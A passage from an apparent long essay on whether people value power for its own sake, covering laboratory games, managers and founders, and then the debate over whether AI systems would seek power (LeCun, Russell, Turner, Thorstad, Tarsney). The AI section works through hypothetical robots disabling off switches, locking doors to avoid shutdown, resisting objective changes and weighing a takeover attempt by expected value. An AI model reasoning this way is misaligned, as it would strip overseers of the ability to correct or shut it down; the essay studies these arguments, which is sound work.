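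Gidseg argues that capricious players, who gave their partners more in some rounds and less in others, must value power for itself, because every round started from the same earnings and a player who cared what her partner got would have no reason to switch. Capricious players also bought more power that they didn't use than other players did. Benevolent players would pay as much for power over worthless points as for power over money, so although they look like ordinary altruists, they may have enjoyed being able to help more than they cared about the help.

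However, in some rounds players could only raise their partners' earnings, and in others they could only lower them. A player who did both may have been trying out whichever option each round offered. Someone who enjoys power would behave this way, but so would someone who wanted something to do during an hour in a laboratory.

The result with worthless points makes this worry more serious. Changing a man's worthless points from 12.30 to 13 has almost no effect on him, so control over them is hardly power over him. If players pay as much to change the points as to change his earnings, then perhaps they just enjoy changing numbers, whether or not the change affects him.

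That explanation is hard to reconcile with the charity version of the Power Game, where players could change a number that represented real money and almost none of them paid just to change it. Perhaps players need to feel that someone receives something, even if it is worthless. A simple test would be to sell players control over points that belong to nobody. If they paid as much for that control, we would have to conclude that much of what looks like a desire for power in these games is a desire to play.

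Malevolent players are a partial exception. Those who played for money before playing for points bought much less power over points. They seem to have wanted to leave their partners with less money, which they couldn't do by taking away worthless points. They may have wanted to restore equality rather than act out of spite, since paying for power left them with less money than their partners.

### Is setting a stranger's pay dominance?

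A player who sets a stranger's pay has power over him but doesn't dominate him, because he doesn't fear her, obey an order or give up a plan of his own. In the Power Game, he never learns whether anyone decided his pay. Gomez-Martinez and Herz deliberately left out the kind of power closest to dominance, the ability to impose an outcome on people whose interests conflict with one's own.

Some of the results suggest that most people who pay don't have a dominance motive. Gidseg varied what the partner would find out. In one treatment, the partner learned only that another player had influenced his earnings. In another, he received a copy of that player's instructions and saw exactly what she had done to him. Someone who wants to be feared should care about this difference, but it had no effect on what players did. It also made no difference whether a player knew for certain that she was in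 charge or knew only that she had an even chance of being in charge.

The results on personality and sex don't fit a desire for dominance either. In Gidseg's experiment, more agreeable players tended to spend more on power, whereas we would expect people who want to dominate others to be less agreeable. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found no difference between what men and women would pay for power, but men scored higher than women on Suessenbach and colleagues' questionnaire about coercing others. So the experiments and the questionnaire probably measure different desires.

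Some evidence points the other way. At least one in five consistent players would pay for a power that could only hurt a stranger, and people who pay more to choose favour social hierarchy slightly more. Russell's official who enjoys refusing building permits might well pay for such a power and favour hierarchy too. But the players in these games more often resemble the trustee who enjoys deciding strangers' fortunes without wanting them to obey him.

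An experiment on dominance would need someone who can resist. For example, players could pay to have a stranger copy out a page of the telephone directory, a copy they have no use for. Half of the players would learn that the stranger was happy to do it, and the other half that he had asked not to. Players who want only to decide what strangers do should pay about the same in both groups, while players who want to dominate should pay more when the stranger objects.

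### Pounds and pence

People give up very little money in these experiments. Gomez-Martinez and Herz exchanged 1,200 points for £1, so participants would give up about 4p on average to choose. Even those who wanted to choose would give up only about 14p on average. These amounts sound larger as percentages. A nurse who gave up 8.2% of a £40,000 salary would lose £3,280 a year, but we can't infer that she would do so from her willingness to give up 14p.

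Players gave up even less than these prices suggest, because the researchers paid them for only a few of their decisions. Gidseg's players made 50 decisions and were paid for one, chosen at random, so spending a dollar on power in a single round cost a player 2 cents on average. If she wanted to determine what her partner actually earned, the lower cost was no advantage, because her decision also had only a one-in-50 chance of taking effect. But if she enjoyed the act of choosing, she got that enjoyment every time, for an average of only 2 cents.

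Gomez-Martinez and Herz argue that their figures are more likely to be too low than too high. Choosing once between two allocations for two strangers is a very limited power, and people may enjoy broader power more. They may also enjoy power more when it is useful to them for other reasons, all of which the experiment removed. This seems reasonable, since a person who would pay only pennies to set a stranger's earnings might give up a lot to run a country. But she might also tire of deciding things for others once it took up her time and people began to complain.

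So a large minority of people seem to want power over others for its own sake, at least for an hour and when it costs them a couple of dollars at most. Pikulina and Tergiman suggest that satisfying this desire may be one of the private benefits that economists think managers get from controlling firms, where people can give up far more to stay in charge.

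## What do managers and founders give up to keep control?

A founder who refuses to hand over her company may give up millions, and she has months to think about it. But her choice is harder to interpret than that of a player in a laboratory game, because running a company also brings her a salary, admiration and freedom from a boss. Psychologists who study managers have mostly measured how much managers want power, not what they would give up for it.

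### Managers who want power

McClelland and Burnham (1976), in *Power Is the Great Motivator*, argued that good managers in large companies want power more than they want to be liked or to achieve things themselves. People with a strong need to achieve prefer to do the work on their own, but a manager has to get it done through others. They define the desire for power as wanting to be strong and influential and to have an impact, which is much broader than a dominance motive. One of their examples is Ken Briggs (not his real name), a very successful salesman whose company made him a manager. He scored above the 90th percentile for achievement and around the 15th for power. He delegated little, criticised his staff and never rewarded them. After years of being miserable, he went back to selling.

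McClelland and Burnham scored stories written by more than 50 managers at one large company, and judged each manager by the morale of the people under him. More than 70% of the managers scored higher on desire for power than the average person. Among sales managers, 80% of the better ones wanted power more than they wanted to be liked, compared with 10% of the worse ones. In research, product development and operations, the figures were 73% and 22%. McClelland and Burnham think this is because a manager who needs to be liked makes exceptions for individuals, such as giving someone time off to look after a sick wife, which the rest of the staff find unfair.

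These percentages compare two desires within the same person, so a manager could count as wanting power more just because he cared little about being liked. Morale is also an indirect measure of how well someone manages. McClelland and Burnham could check it against results only in sales, where districts with higher morale early in 1973 tended to increase their sales more that year. Burnham was running a consulting firm at the time, and he and McClelland recommended in the article that companies select and train managers along these lines.

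The article also distinguishes wanting power for oneself from wanting it for the institution. Some managers wrote stories that had a lot to do with power but showed little self-control. An earlier study had found that people like this were more likely to be rude, drink too much, try to exploit others sexually, and collect fancy cars and big offices. Other managers wrote about people who restrained themselves and used power on someone else's behalf. The subordinates of these "institutional" managers had the highest morale, and the managers themselves seemed willing to sacrifice some of their own interests for the company.

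This distinction is about how people use power, so it doesn't show who wants power for its own sake. An institutional manager might love making decisions, and a man with a fancy car and a big office might mainly want people to admire him. The case of George Prentice, a sales manager whose stories fitted the institutional type, is more informative. Colleagues said he would "walk over his grandmother" to get ahead, and he threatened his staff with dire consequences if they disobeyed. At a workshop he learned that this style was counterproductive, and he began to coach people instead. McClelland and Burnham think he had copied his threats from senior executives. If so, he dominated people because he thought it worked, and stopped when he found that it didn't. But this is a single case, told by advocates of the workshops.

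### Do managers who want power rise further?

McClelland and Richard Boyatzis followed managers at a telecommunications company and published the results in 1982. They looked for a "leadership motive pattern", meaning at least a moderate desire for power, a desire for affection no stronger than the desire for power, and above-average self-control. Among 144 men without engineering duties, those with the pattern had won more promotions after eight and 16 years. The pattern did not predict promotions among 92 men with engineering duties, perhaps because engineers are promoted for their technical work.

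Wolff (2019), in *On the role of power and affiliation motives for leadership and selfishness*, tabulates a later study by Ann Howard, who looked at many of the same men after 25 years. By then the advantage had disappeared, and the pattern was unrelated to career success in either group. The desire for power on its own had almost no correlation with success (0.03 and 0.08). Among the men without engineering duties, those who cared more about affection had done somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.25). So McClelland may have been right that wanting to be liked holds managers back, at least in that company and generation, but he may have overestimated how much wanting power helps them.

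Other tests gave mixed results. In *The power motive and managerial success*, Cornelius and Lane studied a language-teaching company. Among its 18 curriculum directors, those who wanted power more than affection worked at larger centres but scored lower on administrative efficiency. Among its 21 centre managers, this preference predicted neither centre size nor efficiency. *Leadership Measure Stanford MBAs* reports that Stanford gave its MBA students a set of tests, including one of McClelland's, and that most comparisons with their careers 20 years later showed no significant differences.

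Steinmann and colleagues (2015) challenged the idea that good managers don't need affection. They tested 70 managers and found that a desire for power went with higher career success and better team results when the manager also had strong self-control and a strong desire for good relationships. The managers rated their own success, which is a weakness. *Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors* (2016) covered 70 pairs of leaders and followers and included the followers' answers. Followers were more satisfied with leaders who combined desires for power, achievement and good relationships, but did not perform any better under them.

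Wolff reviewed 24 samples with 2,113 participants in all and hesitated to draw a definite conclusion because the studies' methods and results varied so much. Even a consistent link between wanting power and managing well would not show whether good managers want power for its own sake.

### Founders who stay in charge

Founders' choices come closer to testing how much money people would give up to keep control. A new company usually needs money and skills that its founder lacks, and the people who can supply them want a say in return. *The founder's dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) calls this a choice between being "rich" and being "king". A founder who gives up shares to attract good partners, staff and investors tends to build a more valuable company, but often loses the job of chief executive.

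Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, tested this on 6,130 American companies in technology and the life sciences, using surveys from 2005 to 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if the founders and other insiders held most of the seats on the board. He then compared these scores with the value that investors had put on the company in its latest round of funding, allowing for differences such as its age and the experience of its staff. For each point a founder had given up, the company was worth about 17% to 22% more. Wasserman describes these figures as the loss from keeping control, but his coefficients imply a loss of about 15% to 18%. (A company worth $122 is 22% more valuable than one worth $100, but the cheaper one is only 18% less valuable.)

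That gap is in the value of companies, but a founder cares about the value of her own shares. Suppose she owns half of a company worth $10 million. If a new chief executive makes it worth $12 million and she keeps all her shares, she gains $1 million. If she has to give up half her shares to get there, her stake falls from $5 million to $3 million, and keeping control would have made her richer. In a talk, *Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman said that founders who had kept both the top job and control of the board held stakes worth, on average, only 52% as much as those of founders who had kept neither.

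So a founder who keeps full control might end up with $5.2 million where another has $10 million. The $4.8 million difference isn't necessarily what she gave up for power, because companies that do badly have trouble attracting investors, and their founders keep control because nobody offers to take it. Wasserman dealt with part of this problem by comparing each company with itself at different times, so the result can't be explained by some companies being weaker from the start. But a company's prospects can also change along the way. If a drug company gets good trial results in its fourth year, investors may offer a high price and demand board seats in the same week. The trial results would then have raised the company's value and led the founder to lose control, though neither change caused the other. Wasserman acknowledges that control and value may each influence the other.

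Many founders also lose control without choosing to. Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of the five seats on its board, which then replaced him as chief executive. Founders like him count as having given up control, though some would have sacrificed a great deal to keep it.

### What the founder is paying for

A founder can knowingly give up money for control only if she believes that keeping control will leave her with less. If she thinks her company will triple in value under her and stagnate under anyone else, she expects to get richer by staying. In that case, the price test would measure her confidence in herself rather than her desire for control. Wasserman mentions overconfidence as one reason founders cling to strategies that no longer work.

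Cirne's successor sold Wily for $375 million in 2006, and Cirne admits that he could never have created so much value himself. But he regretted the decisions that had led to his replacement. At his next company, New Relic, he had no co-founder, used his own money for as long as he could, and made sure that he remained chief executive and controlled the board. According to Wasserman, he put keeping control ahead of the company's growth.

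He probably gave up money for control, though after the sale of Wily he may have needed money less than most founders do. Why he wanted control is less clear. Wily's board had replaced him and left him with a narrow technical role, so he may have wanted never to answer to such a board again. The founder of Steria, a French computer services company, turned away co-founders and outside investors and gave his employees no shares. He wanted "to remain independent and master of his own destiny", which is a desire for autonomy.

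Other founders are attached to what they have made. The Jerusalem Post's *Making the right decisions can be more emotional than you'd think* reports that some think of the company as their "baby" and want to see it through the way they imagined it. They resemble Russell's politician with measures to enact. But founders who feel this way don't always stay in charge. Fortune's *Sometimes it's good to be a sellout* (2011) reports that Farbood Nivi, who founded the educational network Grockit, stepped down as chief executive because he thought that was the only way to recruit someone good enough.

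Investors could separate these motives by offering a founder substitutes for control. If she stepped down, she would get a binding promise that her successor will build the product as she designed it, and a well-funded laboratory where she has no boss and no subordinates. If she accepts, she wanted the product or the freedom. If she refuses, even when they also offer twice as much for her shares, that would suggest she partly wants to command the staff. Investors have little reason to run this experiment, and none of the research above closely resembles it.

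### Lower pay and no boss

Far more people start small businesses than found technology companies, and many of them seem to earn less than they could as employees. Barton Hamilton found in 2000 that self-employed people earned less on average than employees, both at first and later on. Some of the gap comes from self-employed people under-reporting their income, but Wasserman notes that a smaller gap remains after adjusting for this.

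Hamilton suspected that self-employed people accept lower pay than employees in exchange for benefits such as being their own boss, though he couldn't test this. Some may instead overestimate what they will earn, and others may be unable to find a job. Wasserman suggests that founders who keep control account for much of the pay gap, and that those who give it up might earn more than they would have as employees.

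If people do accept lower earnings to work for themselves, many of them can't be doing it for power over others, because they work alone and have nobody to command. A self-employed plumber who turns down an extra £5,000 a year at a large firm may be giving up the money for the freedom to choose her jobs and hours. This fits what Lammers and colleagues found about autonomy, and the sums are much larger than any in their experiments.

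A plumber with six employees might be giving up income for both freedom and power. To separate the two motives, researchers could compare how much pay similar people give up to work alone with how much they give up to run a small firm. If people accept a larger pay cut to run a firm, for the same hours and risk, they could be giving up the extra money to have power over others. They could also be giving it up to have company at work, so the comparison would need a third group of people who share a workshop but have no authority over one another.

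### Private benefits of control

Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for whatever a person gets from controlling a firm and doesn't share with its other owners. A controlling shareholder might enjoy giving orders or seeing her strategy carried out. She might also give her son a job, or have the company buy supplies at an inflated price from another firm she owns. The term covers all of these, so evidence of large private benefits is not necessarily evidence that anyone enjoys power.

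One way to estimate private benefits is to look at sales of large blocks of shares. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10 and a buyer pays $13 each for 400,000 of them, which is 40% of the company and enough to control it. She has paid $1.2 million above the market price. If every shareholder benefited equally from her taking over, she would have little reason to pay extra, so she probably expects to get about $1.2 million that the others won't.

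Most of that is likely to be money. If she has the company overpay her other firm by $300,000 a year for five years, she takes out $1.5 million. She owns 40% of the shares, so she bears $600,000 of the cost and gains $900,000 at the other shareholders' expense. That leaves at most $300,000 of the premium to be explained by the pleasure of being in charge, and a well-paid seat on the board could account for that too. The buyer is also often another company, which can't feel that pleasure. Bidders who expect to extract money can outbid someone who would only enjoy being in charge, because only they can borrow against what they expect to gain.

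However, these prices may also leave out the people who love power most. If a man refuses every offer for his family's firm, there is no sale price from which to estimate how much he values control.

### Who ends up in charge

Some people will give up large sums to stay in control, so it is hard to argue that everyone wants power only for the money. But we can't infer from founders' choices how many of them enjoy command, because a desire for freedom, attachment to the company or overconfidence would lead to the same choices. The few cents that people pay in laboratory experiments are better evidence on this question, even though founders give up millions.

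Managers and founders are also a poor guide to what most people want, because they are not a random sample. People like Ken Briggs leave management, and those who enjoy it stay. Suppose one employee in ten loves being in charge and is twice as likely as the others to win each promotion. The ratio of these people to the others starts at 10 to 90 and doubles with each promotion. After three promotions it is 80 to 90, so they hold almost half of the senior posts.

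It is uncertain whether real promotions work this way. McClelland and Burnham found that most managers wanted power more than the average person does, but they may have come to want it on the job. In Howard's results, the desire for power hardly affected how far men rose once they were managers, so any selection may happen mostly when people first decide whether to become managers. The people who decide promotions may also reward the wrong qualities, since Wolff concludes that people tend to mistake selfish behaviour for effective leadership.

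Investors, by contrast, can select against founders who love power. Wasserman describes a study in which two entrepreneurs said they had trouble raising money because investors thought they cared too little about getting rich. A founder who wants control above all may also turn down the money that would have made her company large, and end up running a company of 20 people instead of holding a minor role in one of 2,000. We should therefore expect fewer people who love power at the head of large investor-backed companies than Russell's theory predicts, apart from founders who did so well that investors let them keep control.

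In politics, nobody buys out a leader who wants to stay. The psychologist David Winter scored American presidents' first inaugural addresses for the desire for power. Presidents who scored higher were more likely to take the country into a war, with a correlation of 0.52 in a sample of at most 31, according to Wolff's table. A president who already expects a war may talk more about strength, so the speeches may reflect the situation as much as the president's motives. But if even part of the correlation comes from presidents' desire for power, that desire could matter a great deal to voters, even though few of them share it.

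## Does an AI need a drive to dominate in order to seek power?

Voters have reason to worry about leaders who love power, and many people worry that AI systems, which may one day be smarter than any leader, will love it too. Some prominent scientists think this second worry is confused. They argue that evolution gave certain animals a love of power, and that a machine won't have one unless somebody builds it in. Their critics mostly agree, but reply that a machine could seek power without loving it, just as an armed robber may want power over his victim only to get the money.

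### Intelligence without ambition

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argue that an AI can be intelligent without a drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and point out that this ability doesn't supply the goal. Intelligence, they write, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They say we tend to link intelligence with ambition because our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain rank and leave descendants. They add that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, whereas AI systems did not go through natural selection, so people can make them intelligent without that instinct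 and give them other goals.

The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he treats climate change and nuclear war as serious dangers and subjugation by AI as a "more dubious" one. He argues that people use reason to pursue goals such as beating rivals because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, and that a machine can reason without those goals.

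LeCun has kept making this argument. If the smartest people wanted to dominate others, he told the *Financial Times* in a remark quoted by Futurism, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful, and he was neither. In a post that The Decoder reported, he wrote that humans will remain the "apex species" even when AI is smarter than they are. He expects AI systems to be like a politician's brilliant assistant who doesn't want the politician's job. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun compares AI systems that do science to diligent research assistants. They may be smarter than the scientists who direct them, he says, but "we will still be their boss".

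Some of the evidence for this argument is weak. Zador and LeCun write that dominance is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence, but trials of the hormone have found little evidence that it is linked to dominance. LeCun later claimed that orangutans have no drive to dominate, but the males threaten and fight one another. The argument doesn't depend on either claim, only on the premise that a desire to dominate is one particular motive, which a mind can have or lack. The animal experiments support this premise rather well, since only some mice sought out fights and the pleasure of winning seemed to depend on dopamine. A motive that depends on such specific mechanisms won't appear in a computer just because the computer is good at solving problems.

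An AI might acquire a drive to dominate without evolving one. The computer scientist Alex Turner points out that evolution produced a survival instinct, but other processes might produce one too. AI systems might also begin to evolve. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that evolving systems could be dangerous long before they matched human intelligence, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). The best-known reply to Zador and LeCun, however, allows for the possibility that an AI has no drive to dominate.

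### Fetching the coffee

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several AI researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. If there is any chance that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person, then its best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. The robot would press it because it can't fetch coffee once it is off, not because it hates the person, fears death or enjoys control.

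In this example, pressing the button has no drawback for the robot. Now take a milder case in which the robot can only disable its own off switch, and doing so makes the coffee less valuable. Suppose that delivering the coffee is otherwise worth 1, and that there is a 0.1 chance of someone switching the robot off before it arrives. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9. If disabling the switch lowers the coffee's value by 0.02, perhaps because the coffee cools a little in the meantime, the robot gets 0.98 and does better to disable it. If disabling the switch lowers the value by 0.2, the robot gets 0.8 and does better to leave it alone. In general, the robot does better to disable the switch if this lowers the coffee's value by less than 0.1, the expected loss from the risk of shutdown.

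In a price test, this robot would give up part of its reward for control over the switch, much as players in the Power Game gave up money to set a stranger's earnings. But a removal test would show how the robot differs from the players, because it would give up nothing for control if nobody were ever going to switch it off.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Robots that fetch coffee, trade shares or look for a cure for cancer would all do worse if someone turned them off. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading advocate of this idea, also holds that intelligence has no intrinsic connection to an agent's final goals. So although Bostrom fears AI and LeCun doesn't, both think that being intelligent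 doesn't make a machine want to dominate. They disagree about what an intelligent machine would do to achieve an ordinary goal.

Zador objected that attacking people is rarely the best plan, because they would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He compared the killer robot to someone looking for two numbers that add up to 4 who picks 642 and −638, which is a solution but not a natural one. In the switch example, the risk of retaliation makes disabling the switch less worthwhile. If disabling it lowers the robot's payoff by 0.02 and also brings a 15% chance that people destroy the robot before it delivers anything, the robot's expected payoff is only about 0.83, so it should leave the switch alone.

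Zador added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Stuart Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Zador is right that retaliation matters, but that makes the robot's restraint depend on its weakness. If a more capable robot faced only a 5% chance of retaliation, disabling the switch would have an expected value of 0.93 and would again be the better choice.

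### Giving the machine a better objective

LeCun's main answer was that nobody would build such a robot. He wrote that a person would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared the worry to a fear that cars without brakes will kill people. Such cars would kill people, but that is no reason to expect engineers to leave out the brakes. In the coffee example, a designer could subtract 0.5 whenever the robot touches its off switch. Disabling the switch would then score 0.48, well below 0.9.

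But a penalty only works for actions the designer has thought of. Suppose the robot can lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, and doing so loses it 0.03. It would get 0.97 and avoid the penalty. If the designer added a penalty for locking doors, the robot might hide in the garage. Richard Mallah, who also took part in the debate, argued that there are too many such exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

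LeCun agreed that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective, so he wanted designers to be able to change it when problems appear. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Stuart Russell thought the example proved his own point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people even though its engineers were not stupid. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since the company had noticed the bad effects and dealt with them.

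Facebook could change its system's objective because the system didn't try to prevent the change, but a robot that plans ahead might. Suppose a robot judges every plan by how much coffee it will fetch. If engineers are going to make it fetch tea from tomorrow, it has a reason to stop them, because it would fetch less coffee. Being able to correct mistakes is therefore a poor safeguard against the machines that most need correcting. LeCun replied that in 2019 essentially no AI system was autonomous in this way, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks with no regard to the objective. That is less true now. Tarsney describes "language agents", in which a user states an objective, a language model plans how to achieve it, and software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in.

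LeCun also pointed out that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He argued that a second machine, built only to neutralise a dangerous one, would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, suspected that Stuart Russell would see such machines as a further danger, since they would have weapons and could have faulty objectives. LeCun answered that they would be more like police, with authority over AI systems but not over people.

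LeCun was also right that the robot no longer has a reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, because its motive is purely instrumental. But many tasks don't end. Elliot Olds, whose comment started the debate, gave the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market. However much it had made, it could still make more if it stayed on.

LeCun's claim that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones is more doubtful. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans dominate one another? But an ape that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from commanding others. And instrumental desires can be very strong. A man with diabetes doesn't want insulin for its own sake, but he would try very hard to get it if he might die without it.

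LeCun's comparison with a politician's assistant is also less reassuring than it seems, because an assistant who doesn't want his boss's job may still care enough about something else to control his boss. Baron Holstein, who wanted neither wealth nor fame, blackmailed his superiors to get the foreign policy he preferred.

LeCun still thinks that the right objectives would solve the problem. In a February 2026 post, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he argues that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wants to build AI systems that can only fulfil the goals we give them, within guardrails they cannot break. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares this to the careful engineering and regulation that make aeroplanes safe. The coffee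 argument wouldn't apply to a robot that could not interfere with its shutdown, but someone would still have to define "interfere" in a way that covers cases like the kitchen door.

Stuart Russell proposes instead to make the machine unsure what people want. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its plan is what its owner wants, which would be worth 1, and a 10% chance that the plan would do serious harm, worth −5. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, it can expect 0.4 (0.9 minus 0.5). If it leaves the switch alone, and its owner uses it only to prevent the harm, it can expect 0.9, so it has an instrumental reason to leave the switch alone. However, this works only while the robot remains unsure and trusts its owner to recognise the harm in time.

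### Would most goals favour staying on?

The coffee example is about a single goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove something similar about most goals. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a score, and the agent follows the plan that earns it the most reward.

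A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent must go left or right and can't turn back. Left leads to a single final state, in which it is switched off, and right leads to a choice of three others. The agent stays in its final state for ever and cares only about its average reward in the long run. If the reward for each final state is drawn at random, independently and from the same range, all four are equally likely to have the highest reward. An agent with random goals would therefore go right, and avoid being switched off, 75% of the time.

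The scores don't have to be independent for this to work. Any four different scores, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Six of these give the highest score to the state in which the agent is off, and the other 18 give it to a state on the right. Turner and colleagues are counting reassignments of this kind when they claim that something holds for "most" reward functions.

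Their theorem covers much more complicated environments, but guarantees only that at least half of the reassignments favour the option that leads to more possible futures. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises that minimum to three-quarters for one simple environment. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

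Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If the scores in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent can expect a score of 0.5 on the left, where it has no choice, and 0.75 on the right, where it can choose the best of three. So it has more power on the right, even though there are no other people in the example. Power in this sense is closer to autonomy than to power over others.

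The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that the agent always finds the best plan and that every reassignment of scores has equal weight. The small case also assumes that the agent is patient. An agent that cared mostly about the next few minutes might go left if reaching the three states on the right meant walking down an unpleasant corridor.

### What counting goals can't show

Turner later described the 2019 debate as confused. He thought the participants should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given their beliefs about the machine's environment and possible objectives. This criticism is fair, because neither side's argument gave a probability. Stuart Russell had shown that seeking power is the best plan for one robot with one objective, and LeCun and Zador had replied that sensible people wouldn't build that robot.

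Turner has also come to criticise his own theorem for treating the reward function as the agent's goal. Engineers use rewards to shape a system's behaviour during training, but the system may not end up wanting the reward. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for tidying her room may come to like tidiness, or tidy out of habit, without wanting praise. Turner now also thinks it was a mistake to focus on agents that follow the best possible plan for a reward function. The sequel partly addresses this by including agents that don't find the best plan, as long as someone can redirect them towards different outcomes.

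The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the method of counting states. He imagines replacing the state in which the agent is off with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If there were ten such states on the left in the small case, the best state would be on the left ten times in 13. By this reasoning, we could make most agents harmless by adding more sheep. If this seems absurd because an agent wouldn't care which sheep it was counting, then counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do, in the original case as well as in Dreamland.

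Thorstad also argues that the goals an agent might have had tell us little about the agent as it is. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values he puts on these acts would make one of the crimes his first choice. But this doesn't show that he nearly became a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, just as engineers don't assign a machine's goals at random.

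These are good objections to using the theorem as a forecast. They don't affect the coffee example, where we know the goal and don't have to count anything. A defender of the theorem could also reply that people want machines to do things like sell shoes or cure diseases, and a machine that is off or counting sheep can't do either. That seems right, but the reply relies on knowing which goals people will give machines, and LeCun can then ask which safeguards they will add.

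### Power that can't be ranked

The philosopher Tarsney defends part of the case for instrumental convergence with fewer assumptions. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Staying on is roughly such an option compared with being shut down, since a machine that is on can still choose to do nothing.

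But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that it is then sometimes impossible to say which position gives an agent more power, in a sense that predicts which one it will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a one-in-three chance each. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, leaving the other three with a one-in-six chance each. The table gives the chance that the agent gets an outcome it likes.

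| | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three of the four outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome would rather rule that outcome out, while an agent that likes only one outcome would rather favour it. If we don't know which kind of agent we have, we can't use instrumental convergence to predict what it will choose.

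Tarsney thinks we can predict more about an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Such power is useful for nearly every goal, so the agent only has to decide whether seeking it is worth the risk. Suppose an agent can achieve 60% of what it wants by cooperating with people, nearly 100% by taking control, and nothing if it tries to take control and fails. It should try if its chance of success is better than about 60%. If cooperation would get it 95%, its chance of success would have to be better than about 95%. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what AI agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and seeking power is usually risky.

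### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad argues that people who fear a catastrophe need a much stronger claim than that power is useful. They need to show that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may likewise find power useful without being willing to do terrible things to get it.

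The theorem doesn't close this gap. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad replies that an agent could just as well keep its options open in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

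Tarsney, too, leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself would take it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. People compete for power when they want different toppings and won't give way. A robot's off switch is a clear case of this, because if the owner wants the robot off and the robot's goal requires it to stay on, only one of them can succeed. But a robot that keeps itself on takes one decision away from its owner, which is far from dominating her.

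Others base their fears on the mistakes that AI systems make in training. In one experiment, an agent had learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligent system that tries to cure cancer as quickly as possible by giving everyone tumours to test treatments on. Thorstad replies that the system in the experiment was very simple, and that systems with much broader training should make fewer mistakes of this kind. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

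This answer shows that GPT-4o could tell what was wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence of what a similar system would do if it ran a laboratory, because the model didn't have to give anything up to say the right thing. Questionnaires about people's motives have the same weakness.

Thorstad has shown that the leading arguments don't prove that machines will probably try to take over, but that doesn't make a takeover attempt unlikely. As Tarsney points out, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Bengio thought that the participants in 2019 partly disagreed about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Stuart Russell was not. Deciding how much to guard against a risk requires at least a rough estimate of its probability, and neither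 the coffee example nor the theorem provides one for AI.

### Which evidence about people matters here

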